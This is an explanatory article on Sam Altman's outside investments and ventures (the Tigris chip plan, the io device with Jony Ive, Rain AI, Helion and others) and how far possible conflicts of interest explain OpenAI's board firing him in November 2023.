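# Sam Altman's outside ventures and his firing from OpenAI in November 2023

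## The firing and the reason the board gave

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive since 2019, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to the job five days later. The board gave no example of what he had failed to tell it, and people have argued about the reason ever since. Part of that argument concerns his outside ventures, meaning the companies and funds other than OpenAI that he founded, invested in or raised money for while he was its chief executive. In autumn 2023 these included a planned AI chip company, a planned AI device, a personal stake in the chip startup Rain AI, and a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but that he legally owned.

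### A board that answered to a mission

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The research was expensive, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit business beneath itself to raise money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling (100 times their investment for the first round of investors), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. They also had to agree in writing that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure.

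That made the directors' position unusual. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who owe their duties to the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the purposes of the charity, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce those duties. Altman (2023) described the arrangement in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, months before the board fired him. He wrote that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors" and that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, had no seat on the board.

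The board chose its own members. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the annual filing that American charities must make public, OpenAI said that the directors were the organization's only members and that the members elected the directors. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

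OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo ("the four directors" from here on) voted to remove Altman. Four votes were a majority only because three other directors had left between February and May 2023 and had not been replaced. On the earlier board of nine, a majority required five votes.

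As chief executive, Altman worked for the board, but he was also one of the six directors who supervised the chief executive. The outside directors were not at the company day to day. OpenAI estimated in its tax return that they spent an average of three hours a week on the role, a round figure but probably not far off. Directors in that position learn about a company mostly from what its executives choose to tell them, so a chief executive's frankness matters more to them than to people who work there every day.

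OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and appoints its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman and D'Angelo both sit on the Foundation's board.

### November 17 to 22

On Thursday, Altman represented OpenAI at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco. At noon on Friday, he joined a video call at the board's request. Every director except Brockman was there, and Sutskever told Altman that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman gave this account in a post that night, which O'Brien (2023) relayed in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In a separate call shortly after Altman's, Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat. The board wanted him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

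The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It had warned almost nobody else in advance. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), Altman quickly lost access to his email and company devices, and news of the firing "blindsided" Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday, November 19, the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research group to lead. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them, and he publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

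By Wednesday, November 22, the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but not to the board, and agreed to an investigation of his conduct, which a law firm later carried out. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. OpenAI gave the tax authorities slightly later dates than the public ones, saying that Altman left on November 19 and resumed his post on November 29, the day the new directors took their seats.

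So the board could legally fire Altman but could not in practice keep him out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders", groups such as employees and Microsoft who had a large stake in future profits and whom the company could not replace. That seems a fair explanation of the outcome, but it makes the staff letter weak evidence on whether the board's complaint was sound. The employees had not heard the board's reasons in any detail, and OpenAI had been in talks that year over a sale of employee shares that would value the company at $86 billion.

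### "Not consistently candid"

The board explained the firing in two sentences of its announcement. OpenAI (2023) said that the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It added that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Most later accounts of the firing either build on this candor grievance or try to explain what lay behind it.

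The board's complaint covers only what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them. It leaves open whether he had done anything else wrong. The word "consistently" suggests a pattern rather than one large lie. The harm the directors described was that they could not supervise the company properly because they could not rely on what its chief executive told them.

In its announcement, the board cited no incident, date or document, and did not mention a venture, a product or a dispute over safety. O'Brien reported the next morning that OpenAI had declined to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candor was about. In May 2026, Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). Altman is not a neutral witness, but nothing in the announcement contradicts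 him.

Other explanations appeared within hours. Investors traded theories on social media, and users of the prediction site Manifold Markets began betting on the cause. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* suggested that Sutskever "may have" persuaded the outside directors that Altman was releasing AI products too fast, but added that the full story was not yet known. Bloomberg cited a source with direct knowledge of clashes over safety and commercialization, and the same article reported that Altman's fundraising for new companies had also bothered some directors. By the following Wednesday, reports had tied the firing to an internal research project called Q*.

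The board's phrase fits nearly all of these explanations. A chief executive can be less than candid about safety testing, a product launch, or a company he is raising money for on the side. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records that a former director later described the purpose of the firing as making OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", which is also compatible with any of the explanations. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the board's statement.

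People had also disputed the official reason for an earlier departure from OpenAI's board. When Musk left in 2018, the company said his exit would remove a "potential future conflict" with Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Bloomberg attributes the break to disagreements over safety and commercialization, while Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had lost faith in OpenAI's prospects.

### Conflicts of interest, and Altman's unusual finances

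A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone who makes a decision for an organization could gain personally from it, whether or not they act on that interest. Suppose a hospital needs a new laundry contractor, and one of its board members owns a third of a company bidding for the work. She has a conflict of interest even if her company is the cheapest and the best. Usually, she would tell the rest of the board about her stake (disclosure) and then stay out of the discussion and the vote (recusal). The hospital may still hire her company. But the board can't ask her to step out over a stake it doesn't know about, so both steps depend on her being candid.

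OpenAI had two kinds of rules on conflicts of interest. Under the 2019 structure, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit business, and only directors without such a stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. As OpenAI described it, this rule covered stakes in OpenAI but not stakes in companies that wanted to sell to it. Those fell under a general conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI reported in its 2023 tax return, which Altman signed, that the policy was in writing and that officers and directors had to disclose relevant interests every year. It described its monitoring and enforcement as an annual reminder from the Secretary to board members and officers, who could ask questions about the policy. By that description, the system relied heavily on people volunteering the right information.

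A gap of this kind would matter less for most chief executives, because they have a large stake in the company they run. If they steer a bad contract towards a firm they part-own, they bear some of the loss through their shares. Altman would not have shared the loss in this way. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough to have health insurance, Fox News reported. The tax return is consistent with his statement about pay, listing $64,957 for 2023 plus $11,044 in other compensation. Fortune (2024) gives the total as $76,001, compared with $322,201 for Sutskever.

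Altman said in June 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI because he already had "enough" money, according to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*. He explained his lack of equity again in October 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. Altman confirmed in court that year that he had held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so it is more accurate to say that he had no direct equity.

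*OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024) put Altman's wealth at $2 billion or more in March 2024, none of it from OpenAI. About $1.2 billion was in venture funds with variations on the name Hydrazine Capital, and another $434 million was in funds at Apollo Projects, which backs long-shot technology. He had also led a $500 million investment round in the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy and put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life. The $2 billion is a minimum because many of the private companies he has backed do not disclose the size of his stake.

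These facts can be read in Altman's favor. A chief executive with no shares gains nothing directly when OpenAI puts profit ahead of its mission, which was the temptation the 2019 rules aimed to control. Altman was also open about some of his investments, telling MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro. But having no shares also meant that any serious money he made from OpenAI's rise would come mostly through other companies that sold to OpenAI, bought from it, or found investors more easily because its chief executive was involved. None of this shows that he acted on a financial motive, but it gives a board with a duty to the mission good reason to want to know what he owned and what he was planning.

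It is disputed whether that concern played any part in the vote of November 17. The four directors may have objected to the deals themselves and voted partly for that reason. They may instead have objected to what Altman left out, as part of their complaint about his candor, in which case the same deals might not have counted against him if he had fully disclosed them. Or the ventures may have irritated a few directors and interested reporters while the board acted on other grounds.

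## The chip venture, the AI device and Rain AI

When the board fired Altman, the chip company and the AI device were still plans, while Rain AI was a small startup he had invested in five years earlier. All three would probably have done business with OpenAI if they had succeeded. Altman ran OpenAI and had, or might later have, a personal interest in each of them.

### Tigris

In the weeks before the firing, Altman was traveling to the Middle East to raise money for an AI chip company, code-named Tigris. Bloomberg described the project two days after the firing, in a story that Fortune also ran as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said that the company did not exist yet and that discussions with investors were at an early stage.

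Tigris was meant to compete with Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI computing. Altman pitched something like a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for its own AI work. A TPU does a narrower range of calculations than Nvidia's graphics processors, but it does those that AI models need in huge quantities, so it can be cheaper to run. Such chips take years to develop.

Altman had talked to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and to two state funds, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. He was seeking tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and the device together. Several venture capital firms, including some that already held stakes in OpenAI, were ready to back whatever he started, and Microsoft was also interested in the chip company.

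OpenAI stood to benefit as a customer, since part of the purpose of Tigris, according to Fortune, was to lower the cost of computing ChatGPT's answers. But if Altman had owned a large part of Tigris, he would have gained personally when OpenAI paid more for Tigris chips. Nobody has reported what share he planned to take, or whether OpenAI would have had one. The company had not yet been formed, so the shares may not have been decided.

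The fundraising also overlapped with OpenAI's dealings with investors. The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading the employee share sale at the $86 billion valuation. SoftBank and others wanted to take part but went onto a waitlist for a similar sale later. Two people told Bloomberg that Altman meanwhile urged investors to consider his new ventures.

This probably did not cost OpenAI any money directly, because the proceeds of the share sale were going to employees and there were more willing buyers than shares. But these investors had come to invest in OpenAI, and its chief executive was pointing them towards his own companies. An investor on the waitlist might reasonably have guessed that backing Tigris would improve its chances of getting OpenAI shares later. There is no report that Altman offered such a trade, but a board would want to know that the conversations were happening.

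OpenAI was also considering making AI chips in-house, and around the same time had evaluated a company it might buy to do so, according to the trade publication DCD. In November it hired the former head of Google's TPU work to run its hardware efforts. Under the legal doctrine of "corporate opportunity", an executive who comes across a business his employer might want should normally offer it to the employer first. If OpenAI might have built the chips itself, the directors had a reason to ask why Altman was planning a separate company, though he may already have explained this to them.

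Altman continued the chip venture after his return to OpenAI, and the plan grew. DCD reported that it now included a worldwide network of chip factories, and that he had approached TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. He was also in talks to raise money from Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs several investment funds as well as G42, an AI company that already had a partnership with OpenAI.

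Tigris seems never to have got going as a separate company, and OpenAI developed a chip itself instead. It unveiled the chip in June 2026 as Jalapeño (OpenAI, 2026). The chip is for inference, meaning running a finished model to answer users' requests, rather than for training new models. OpenAI did the core design, and the chip company Broadcom helped turn it into a product and supplied the networking technology. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, well under a year after the firing.

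Shan and colleagues found that the chip outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test, on several leading open models. OpenAI supplied the figures, and they checked the test runs in its lab. They expect production to increase gradually over 2027. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI's aims for the chip include lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. The company wants 10 gigawatts of computing to run on its own chips by 2029, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Microsoft, which had been interested in funding Tigris, is now likely to be a customer for 40 percent of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño*.

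OpenAI got these benefits, which Tigris was meant to bring, without Altman owning a supplier. That weakens the argument that OpenAI needed an outside company to get cheaper chips, but doesn't refute it, because Jalapeño is a chip design and TSMC's factories make the chip. Building new factories around the world would have cost far more than OpenAI could easily have raised in 2023, and a separate company with its own investors might have been a sensible way to do it.

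### The device with Jony Ive

The talks about the device were public about seven weeks before the firing. On September 27, Confino (2023) wrote in *Blockbuster report of OpenAI’s talks with iPhone designer Jony Ive* that The Information had reported that Altman had met Ive to discuss building AI hardware. Ive had led design at Apple until 2019 and now ran his own firm, LoveFrom. The article gave few details about the product and none about who would fund or own it.

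Altman can therefore hardly have hidden the project's existence from his directors, who could have read about it in the press. He could more easily have hidden the fundraising, because Bloomberg did not report until after the firing that he had been discussing the device with SoftBank and the Gulf funds.

It was also unclear whose project the device was. Confino treated the meetings as part of OpenAI's plans, but Bloomberg's November story described a device that Altman was developing with Ive and listed it among his new ventures. Asked about hardware at OpenAI's first developer conference that year, Altman said, "If there's something amazing to do, we'll do it." Axios' *OpenAI's big hardware bet* (2025) recalled the remark. The "we" most naturally means OpenAI, and a director who had followed all this could easily have assumed that the device would be an OpenAI product.

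Altman was also an early investor in Humane, which was developing a voice assistant that clips onto a shirt. In 2023, Humane was a possible competitor to anything he made with Ive. The company raised $241 million, but its product flopped, so his stake can't have been worth much in the end.

In 2024 Ive and Altman announced that they were working together on hardware, and their startup was called io. OpenAI acquired 23 percent of io in the last quarter of 2024 as part of an exclusive partnership, and in May 2025 it agreed to pay $5 billion in its own stock for the rest. It completed the purchase that July, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Finalizes Deal for Jony Ive's 'io' AI Hardware Company* (2025).

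OpenAI paid $5 billion in 2025 for 77 percent of io. Most reports give the price as $6.5 billion, which is best understood as the approximate value of the whole company at that rate. OpenAI got a team of 55 people and whatever they had designed by then. Ive and LoveFrom remain independent, though they took charge of design for OpenAI's products.

Altman probably did not sell a personal stake in io to OpenAI. Axios called io "their startup", meaning his and Ive's, but did not report that he held shares. A shareholder who sold io stock in the deal would have received OpenAI stock, and Altman still held no direct equity in OpenAI in May 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). An indirect holding through a fund is harder to rule out on this evidence.

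Even if Altman made nothing, OpenAI paid billions in stock for a project that its own chief executive had helped to start. Had OpenAI run the project from 2023, it might have kept that stock. But Ive might never have agreed to work inside someone else's company, and his arrangement since the purchase suggests that he values his independence. In that case, OpenAI would have had to pay a lot for him anyway.

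OpenAI has greatly expanded the project since then. Its hardware group had more than 400 employees by July 2026, and a source said the design of the first device was final, according to *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026). Bloomberg describes the device as a portable speaker with a camera and no screen. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it has parts that move on their own, and Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* gives a price above $300 and a possible launch in 2027. OpenAI itself has said much less. In an interview covered in July by *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026), its president, Brockman, promised a "family of devices" that was "coming soon" but gave no date.

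By late November 2026 there was still no product, and Tony Fadell, who worked with Ive at Apple and helped create the iPod and iPhone, was publicly guessing what it might be. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that OpenAI needs its own hardware because Apple's privacy rules keep the company from collecting data through the iPhone's sensors. If Fadell is right, the device matters to OpenAI's main business and is more than a side project the company took over from Altman.

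It has also led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a scheme to take its trade secrets, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. One of the two is Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple did not name Ive in the suit. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the allegations have merit. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). That month OpenAI also accused one of its former employees of taking confidential files to Apple.

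### Rain AI and the letter of intent

Rain AI involved far less money, but it is the clearest conflict of interest of the three, because OpenAI had a written agreement with the startup. Rain was founded in 2017 to make a new kind of AI chip. In an ordinary computer, data constantly moves between the memory and the processor, which uses time and electricity. Rain wanted to do the calculations in or near the memory, and called its design "neuromorphic", meaning loosely modeled on the brain.

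Altman invested in Rain's seed round in 2018. In 2019, while he was chief executive of OpenAI, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available. Wired uncovered the letter in December 2023, a few weeks after the firing. According to a DCD report at the time, Wired also found that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain.

The letter was not legally binding. OpenAI had agreed to buy the chips only if a pilot succeeded, according to *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (Palazzolo, 2026), an article for The Information. The agreement looks to have carried little financial risk for OpenAI, and it would have given the company an early supply of Rain's chips if they worked.

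The letter was useful to Rain straight away, though, because a startup with no product has to persuade investors that somebody will eventually buy one. Rain used both the letter and Altman's investment to attract money. By April 2022 it had raised $33 million in total, so OpenAI's planned order was about one and a half times as large as everything investors had put into the company in its first five years. The order might never arrive, but investors would have found one that large hard to ignore.

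Altman could have gained even if OpenAI never bought a chip. OpenAI's letter made Rain more attractive to investors, so Rain could have sold new shares at a higher price, which would have raised the value of the shares Altman already held. An investor might also have concluded that the order was safer than it looked, because Altman ran OpenAI and owned part of Rain.

Altman's stake of a little over $1 million was a tiny part of his fortune, and it is hard to believe that he would have let it influence OpenAI's chip purchasing. But disclosure lets other people make that judgment. DCD did not report who signed the letter for OpenAI, or whether Altman told the board about his stake and recused himself. If he did both, this was an ordinary conflict that he handled properly.

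By the time the letter came to light, the US government had forced Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund with Saudi ties, to sell its stake in Rain over national security concerns. Rain also reshuffled its leadership in November 2023. In the same period, Altman was asking Saudi Arabia's main state fund to invest in Tigris, a much larger AI chip venture. OpenAI's directors would have had good reason to ask about the political risk, even if they did not object to his owning a chip company.

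At the end of 2023, Rain told investors that it could ship its first chips as early as October 2024. OpenAI never bought any. A planned $150 million funding round then collapsed, and Rain looked for a buyer, with OpenAI among the interested companies, according to Telecomlive's *Chip startup Rain AI backed by Sam Altman up for sale*, which relayed a New York Post report.

During the talks with OpenAI, Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Rain's executives that he did not want their intellectual property but might want some of their staff. The executives then had to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and list their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI hired none of them through this process, and in June 2025 Rain laid off nearly everyone. A few months later OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents, for a price that Palazzolo could not establish.

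OpenAI doesn't appear to have done Altman any favors over Rain. He probably lost most of his investment in the company. A chief executive determined to protect that investment could have pressed for a rescue, and OpenAI could by then pay $5 billion for io. The patent purchase was still a deal between OpenAI and a company in which Altman had invested, so it raises the same questions about disclosure and recusal.

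### Whose interests the ventures served

The outcomes of the three ventures do not support a simple story of self-dealing. OpenAI has its own chip and hardware group, and Altman is not known to have profited from either. Rain AI, the startup he partly owned, failed, and only io's shareholders clearly made money.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The outcomes came after the firing, when reporters and a new board were watching Altman's investments closely. He might have brought the chip and the device inside OpenAI anyway, or only because keeping them outside had become too controversial. The directors who voted in November 2023 also had to judge the plans as they stood. At that time, Tigris was a proposed supplier with unsettled ownership, and nobody knew that OpenAI would buy the device company.

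The other reason is that these three were not typical of his holdings. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers showed a court a list of nine companies that Altman had stakes in and that had done business with OpenAI. According to The Star, those stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Palazzolo names Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras as Altman investments that have benefited from dealing with OpenAI, which now runs some of its models on Cerebras chips. Through Cerebras, Altman has an interest in a company that sells chips to OpenAI. Such an interest was only hypothetical with Tigris and came to nothing with Rain.

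## The view that the ventures helped cause the firing

Almost everything known about how the directors saw Altman's ventures comes from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. Their reports support the claim that the ventures were one of several things that turned directors against him, but not that they were the main reason for the firing. Later accounts have stated the claim more firmly than the original reports did.

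### What Bloomberg and the Journal reported

On the day of the firing, Bloomberg reported that Sutskever and his allies on the board "chafed" at Altman's efforts to raise money off OpenAI's name and were concerned that the new businesses might not share OpenAI's governance model. The article attributed both points to "the person". This could be the source it had mentioned last, who knew about Altman's investment proposal, or an earlier one, who had direct knowledge of his clashes with the board. Someone who knew about the proposal would not necessarily know what directors thought of it. In either case the account rests on one person, and the article gave more prominence to arguments over safety and commercialization.

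Bloomberg's second report, which Fortune carried on November 19, was more cautious. It said that Altman's outside projects had "added complexity" to his dealings with a board he was already at odds with.

Within days of the firing, The Wall Street Journal reported that as Altman took on more AI projects outside the company, directors had also begun to ask how those projects might use OpenAI's technology and intellectual property. It too treated the ventures as a complication, and its sources said the main cause was a slow loss of trust.

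In June 2024 the Journal published an investigation of Altman's personal investments, which it valued at $2.8 billion or more across hundreds of startups, according to Quartz. The Journal reported that some of the directors who removed him felt he had disclosed too little about his startups and could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) repeated this in its summary of an April 2026 Journal article. In that article, the Journal wrote in its own voice that potential conflicts of interest had "contributed" to the ouster. This is the strongest causal wording in any of these reports, though it leaves room for other, larger causes.

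### Four different worries

These reports describe worries about OpenAI's name, its governance, its technology, and Altman's personal gain. A director could have had any one of these worries without the others.

One complaint was that Altman was using OpenAI's reputation to raise money for companies it did not own. It is unclear how much he needed that reputation. After the firing, the investor Vinod Khosla said that his firm hoped Altman would return to OpenAI, but that it would back him in whatever he did next. Khosla evidently had confidence in Altman himself, although much of Altman's standing in 2023 came from ChatGPT's success.

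Bloomberg did not explain the governance concern further, but it would understandably bother a director of a nonprofit. OpenAI's investors had accepted a cap on their returns and a mission that came first. A chip company on ordinary commercial terms could have sold to any AI developer, however careless, and OpenAI's directors would have had no say in it. This objection was to the structure of the new company, so full disclosure would not have removed it.

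The worry about technology was more practical. The device would presumably have run OpenAI's models, and the designers of a chip meant to make ChatGPT cheaper would have wanted to know a lot about how those models work. OpenAI would have had to decide what to share and at what price. Altman would have had an interest on both sides, but OpenAI could probably have dealt with that by having other people negotiate the license.

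Of the four worries, only the one about personal gain depends on what Altman owned. It is also the closest to the board's public complaint about his candor.

Every's *The Case Against Sam Altman* (2023), an essay published four days after the firing, argued that any board could consider conflicts on this scale a fireable offense. It compared Altman with Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, who leased buildings he owned to the company and sold it the trademark for the word "We" for $5.9 million. The essay argued that Altman was similarly placing himself to profit from products OpenAI bought (chips) and products built on its models (the device). It suggested putting the chips, models and hardware under one holding company, so that all of OpenAI's investors would share the gains.

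But Neumann had completed his deals, while Tigris and the device were still plans. The essay also discusses what would have justified a firing, without giving evidence that the four directors reasoned this way.

### How far the evidence goes

Altman was raising money in the weeks before the board acted, which fits the view that the ventures mattered. But Bloomberg's first article also contains a rival explanation for the timing. About a month before the firing, OpenAI reduced Sutskever's responsibilities, which reflected friction between him and both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever later appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner.

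Bloomberg and the Journal relied on anonymous sources, which weakens their reports as evidence. Readers cannot tell which side the sources were on, or whether the two outlets spoke to the same people. People on the directors' side had a reason to make the firing look well founded, and people on Altman's side had a reason to make it look like resentment of his ambition. Either side could have pointed to the ventures to support its account.

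Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave staff a different explanation in a memo quoted by Fortune. He wrote that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance" or any problem with "our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo is good evidence against the idea that directors had caught Altman enriching himself at OpenAI's expense. It is weaker evidence against the claim that his ventures helped cause the firing, because Lightcap was not a director, he was trying to steady the company, and "our" practices need not include those of companies that Altman was starting elsewhere.

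Rain AI supports this view less than its prominence suggests, because there is no good evidence that the directors weighed the letter of intent before they voted. Wired's report on the letter came out after Altman had returned. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman May Have Found a Loophole to Cash in at OpenAI*, which summarized that report, said only that the board "may have looked at" the conflict. Neither of Bloomberg's reports from the weekend of the firing mentions Rain.

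The causal claim has since become stronger without much new evidence. In April 2026 the Journal wrote that directors had "fretted" over how little they knew about Altman's investments. Three weeks later, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), sent Altman a letter about conflicts of interest. Comer wrote that news reporting indicated the board "initially requested that you step down due to" this lack of knowledge. His only source for that sentence was the Journal article, which had described a worry and a contributing factor, but he presented them as the reason for the dismissal. He was also wrong that the board had asked Altman to step down, since it had fired him.

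*Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*, Wieder's Los Angeles Times report on the letter, also stated as fact that concerns about conflicts were part of the reason for the ouster. A group of state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to disclose the board's specific findings on Altman's failure to disclose outside investments, according to Columbia Gorge News. The request implies that the board made such findings, but the board's announcement contained none. The claim probably goes back to the Journal's unnamed sources in all three places, though someone who saw all three might reasonably think that separate investigations had confirmed it.

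### Whether the directors were right to worry

Altman's conduct after 2023 can help show whether a worry about his investments was reasonable, but it cannot prove what the directors were thinking when they voted.

The best test of this view is Helion, the nuclear fusion company, because Altman has far more money in it than in any other company that deals with OpenAI. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he owns about a third of it, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported. The next largest holdings on the list that Musk's lawyers showed the court were $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, according to The Star. His holding in Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was only $3.2 million.

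Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He was then chairman of Helion's board and had invested $375 million in the company the year before. So a year before the vote to fire him, OpenAI's directors had an example of their chief executive recommending a company in which he was heavily invested. The example also counts in Altman's favor, because he took the idea to the board. If he was equally open about his stake, the directors had the information they needed to judge his advice on Helion, even if they lacked the same information about his other investments.

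After Altman's return, the new board said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers. It also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy but never published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether Altman has followed it. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told the Journal in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". He defended Altman again in court in 2026 and said that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Taylor is well placed to know what Altman has told the current board, but he joined after the firing and has no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told the previous one.

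In 2024, OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion, which gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That is narrower than full recusal, because Altman could still suggest a deal with Helion and argue for it.

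According to Business Today's summary of the Journal's reporting, Altman later proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion, which was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its technical promises. The round would have raised Helion's valuation from $5.4 billion to about $35 billion. OpenAI would have received less than 2 percent of the company for its $500 million, while Altman's existing stake would have risen to roughly $10 billion on paper. Altman can benefit from paper gains without selling, because he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he uses to invest in other companies.

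OpenAI turned the investment down. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court. It is reassuring that OpenAI could refuse its chief executive a deal worth billions to him, but less so that some employees did not feel able to discuss it in writing. Recusal is supposed to let the remaining people speak freely, which is difficult when they all know what the chief executive wants.

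OpenAI did sign a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Helion has never sold OpenAI any power, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity commercially. Helion has nevertheless cited the contract to prospective investors, much as Rain used its letter of intent. By April 2026 Helion was seeking a smaller sum, $250 million, at a valuation of $15 billion, which would still nearly triple the paper value of Altman's stake. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, and testified that he knew that month of an agreement but not its details.

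In 2023, Altman approached SoftBank about his new ventures while it was waiting for a chance to buy OpenAI shares. Two years later, while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, he asked it to back Helion too, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally. A director who objected in 2023 to Altman's mixing OpenAI's fundraising with his own would have had the same objection to the Helion request.

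Altman's part in OpenAI's 2024 content deal with Reddit was different because he helped negotiate it. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public that March, and its share price jumped 13 percent on news of the deal. If he still held about that much, he gained roughly $80 million on paper. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that it kept the final approval. That is a reasonable way to handle a known conflict, if the directors approving the terms knew how much he owned. But Altman also called it a "standard corporate recusal", which is odd because he helped negotiate the deal.

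The talks with Stoke Space, a rocket maker, are closer to the complaint that the Journal attributed to the old directors. In summer 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake, partly to build data centers in space. His family office, Hydrazine, had invested in Stoke. The talks came to nothing, and some of OpenAI's current directors did not know about them, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. There is a good case for telling directors early when the chief executive's family owns part of the company he wants to buy, even though many early conversations come to nothing and few boards want to hear about all of them.

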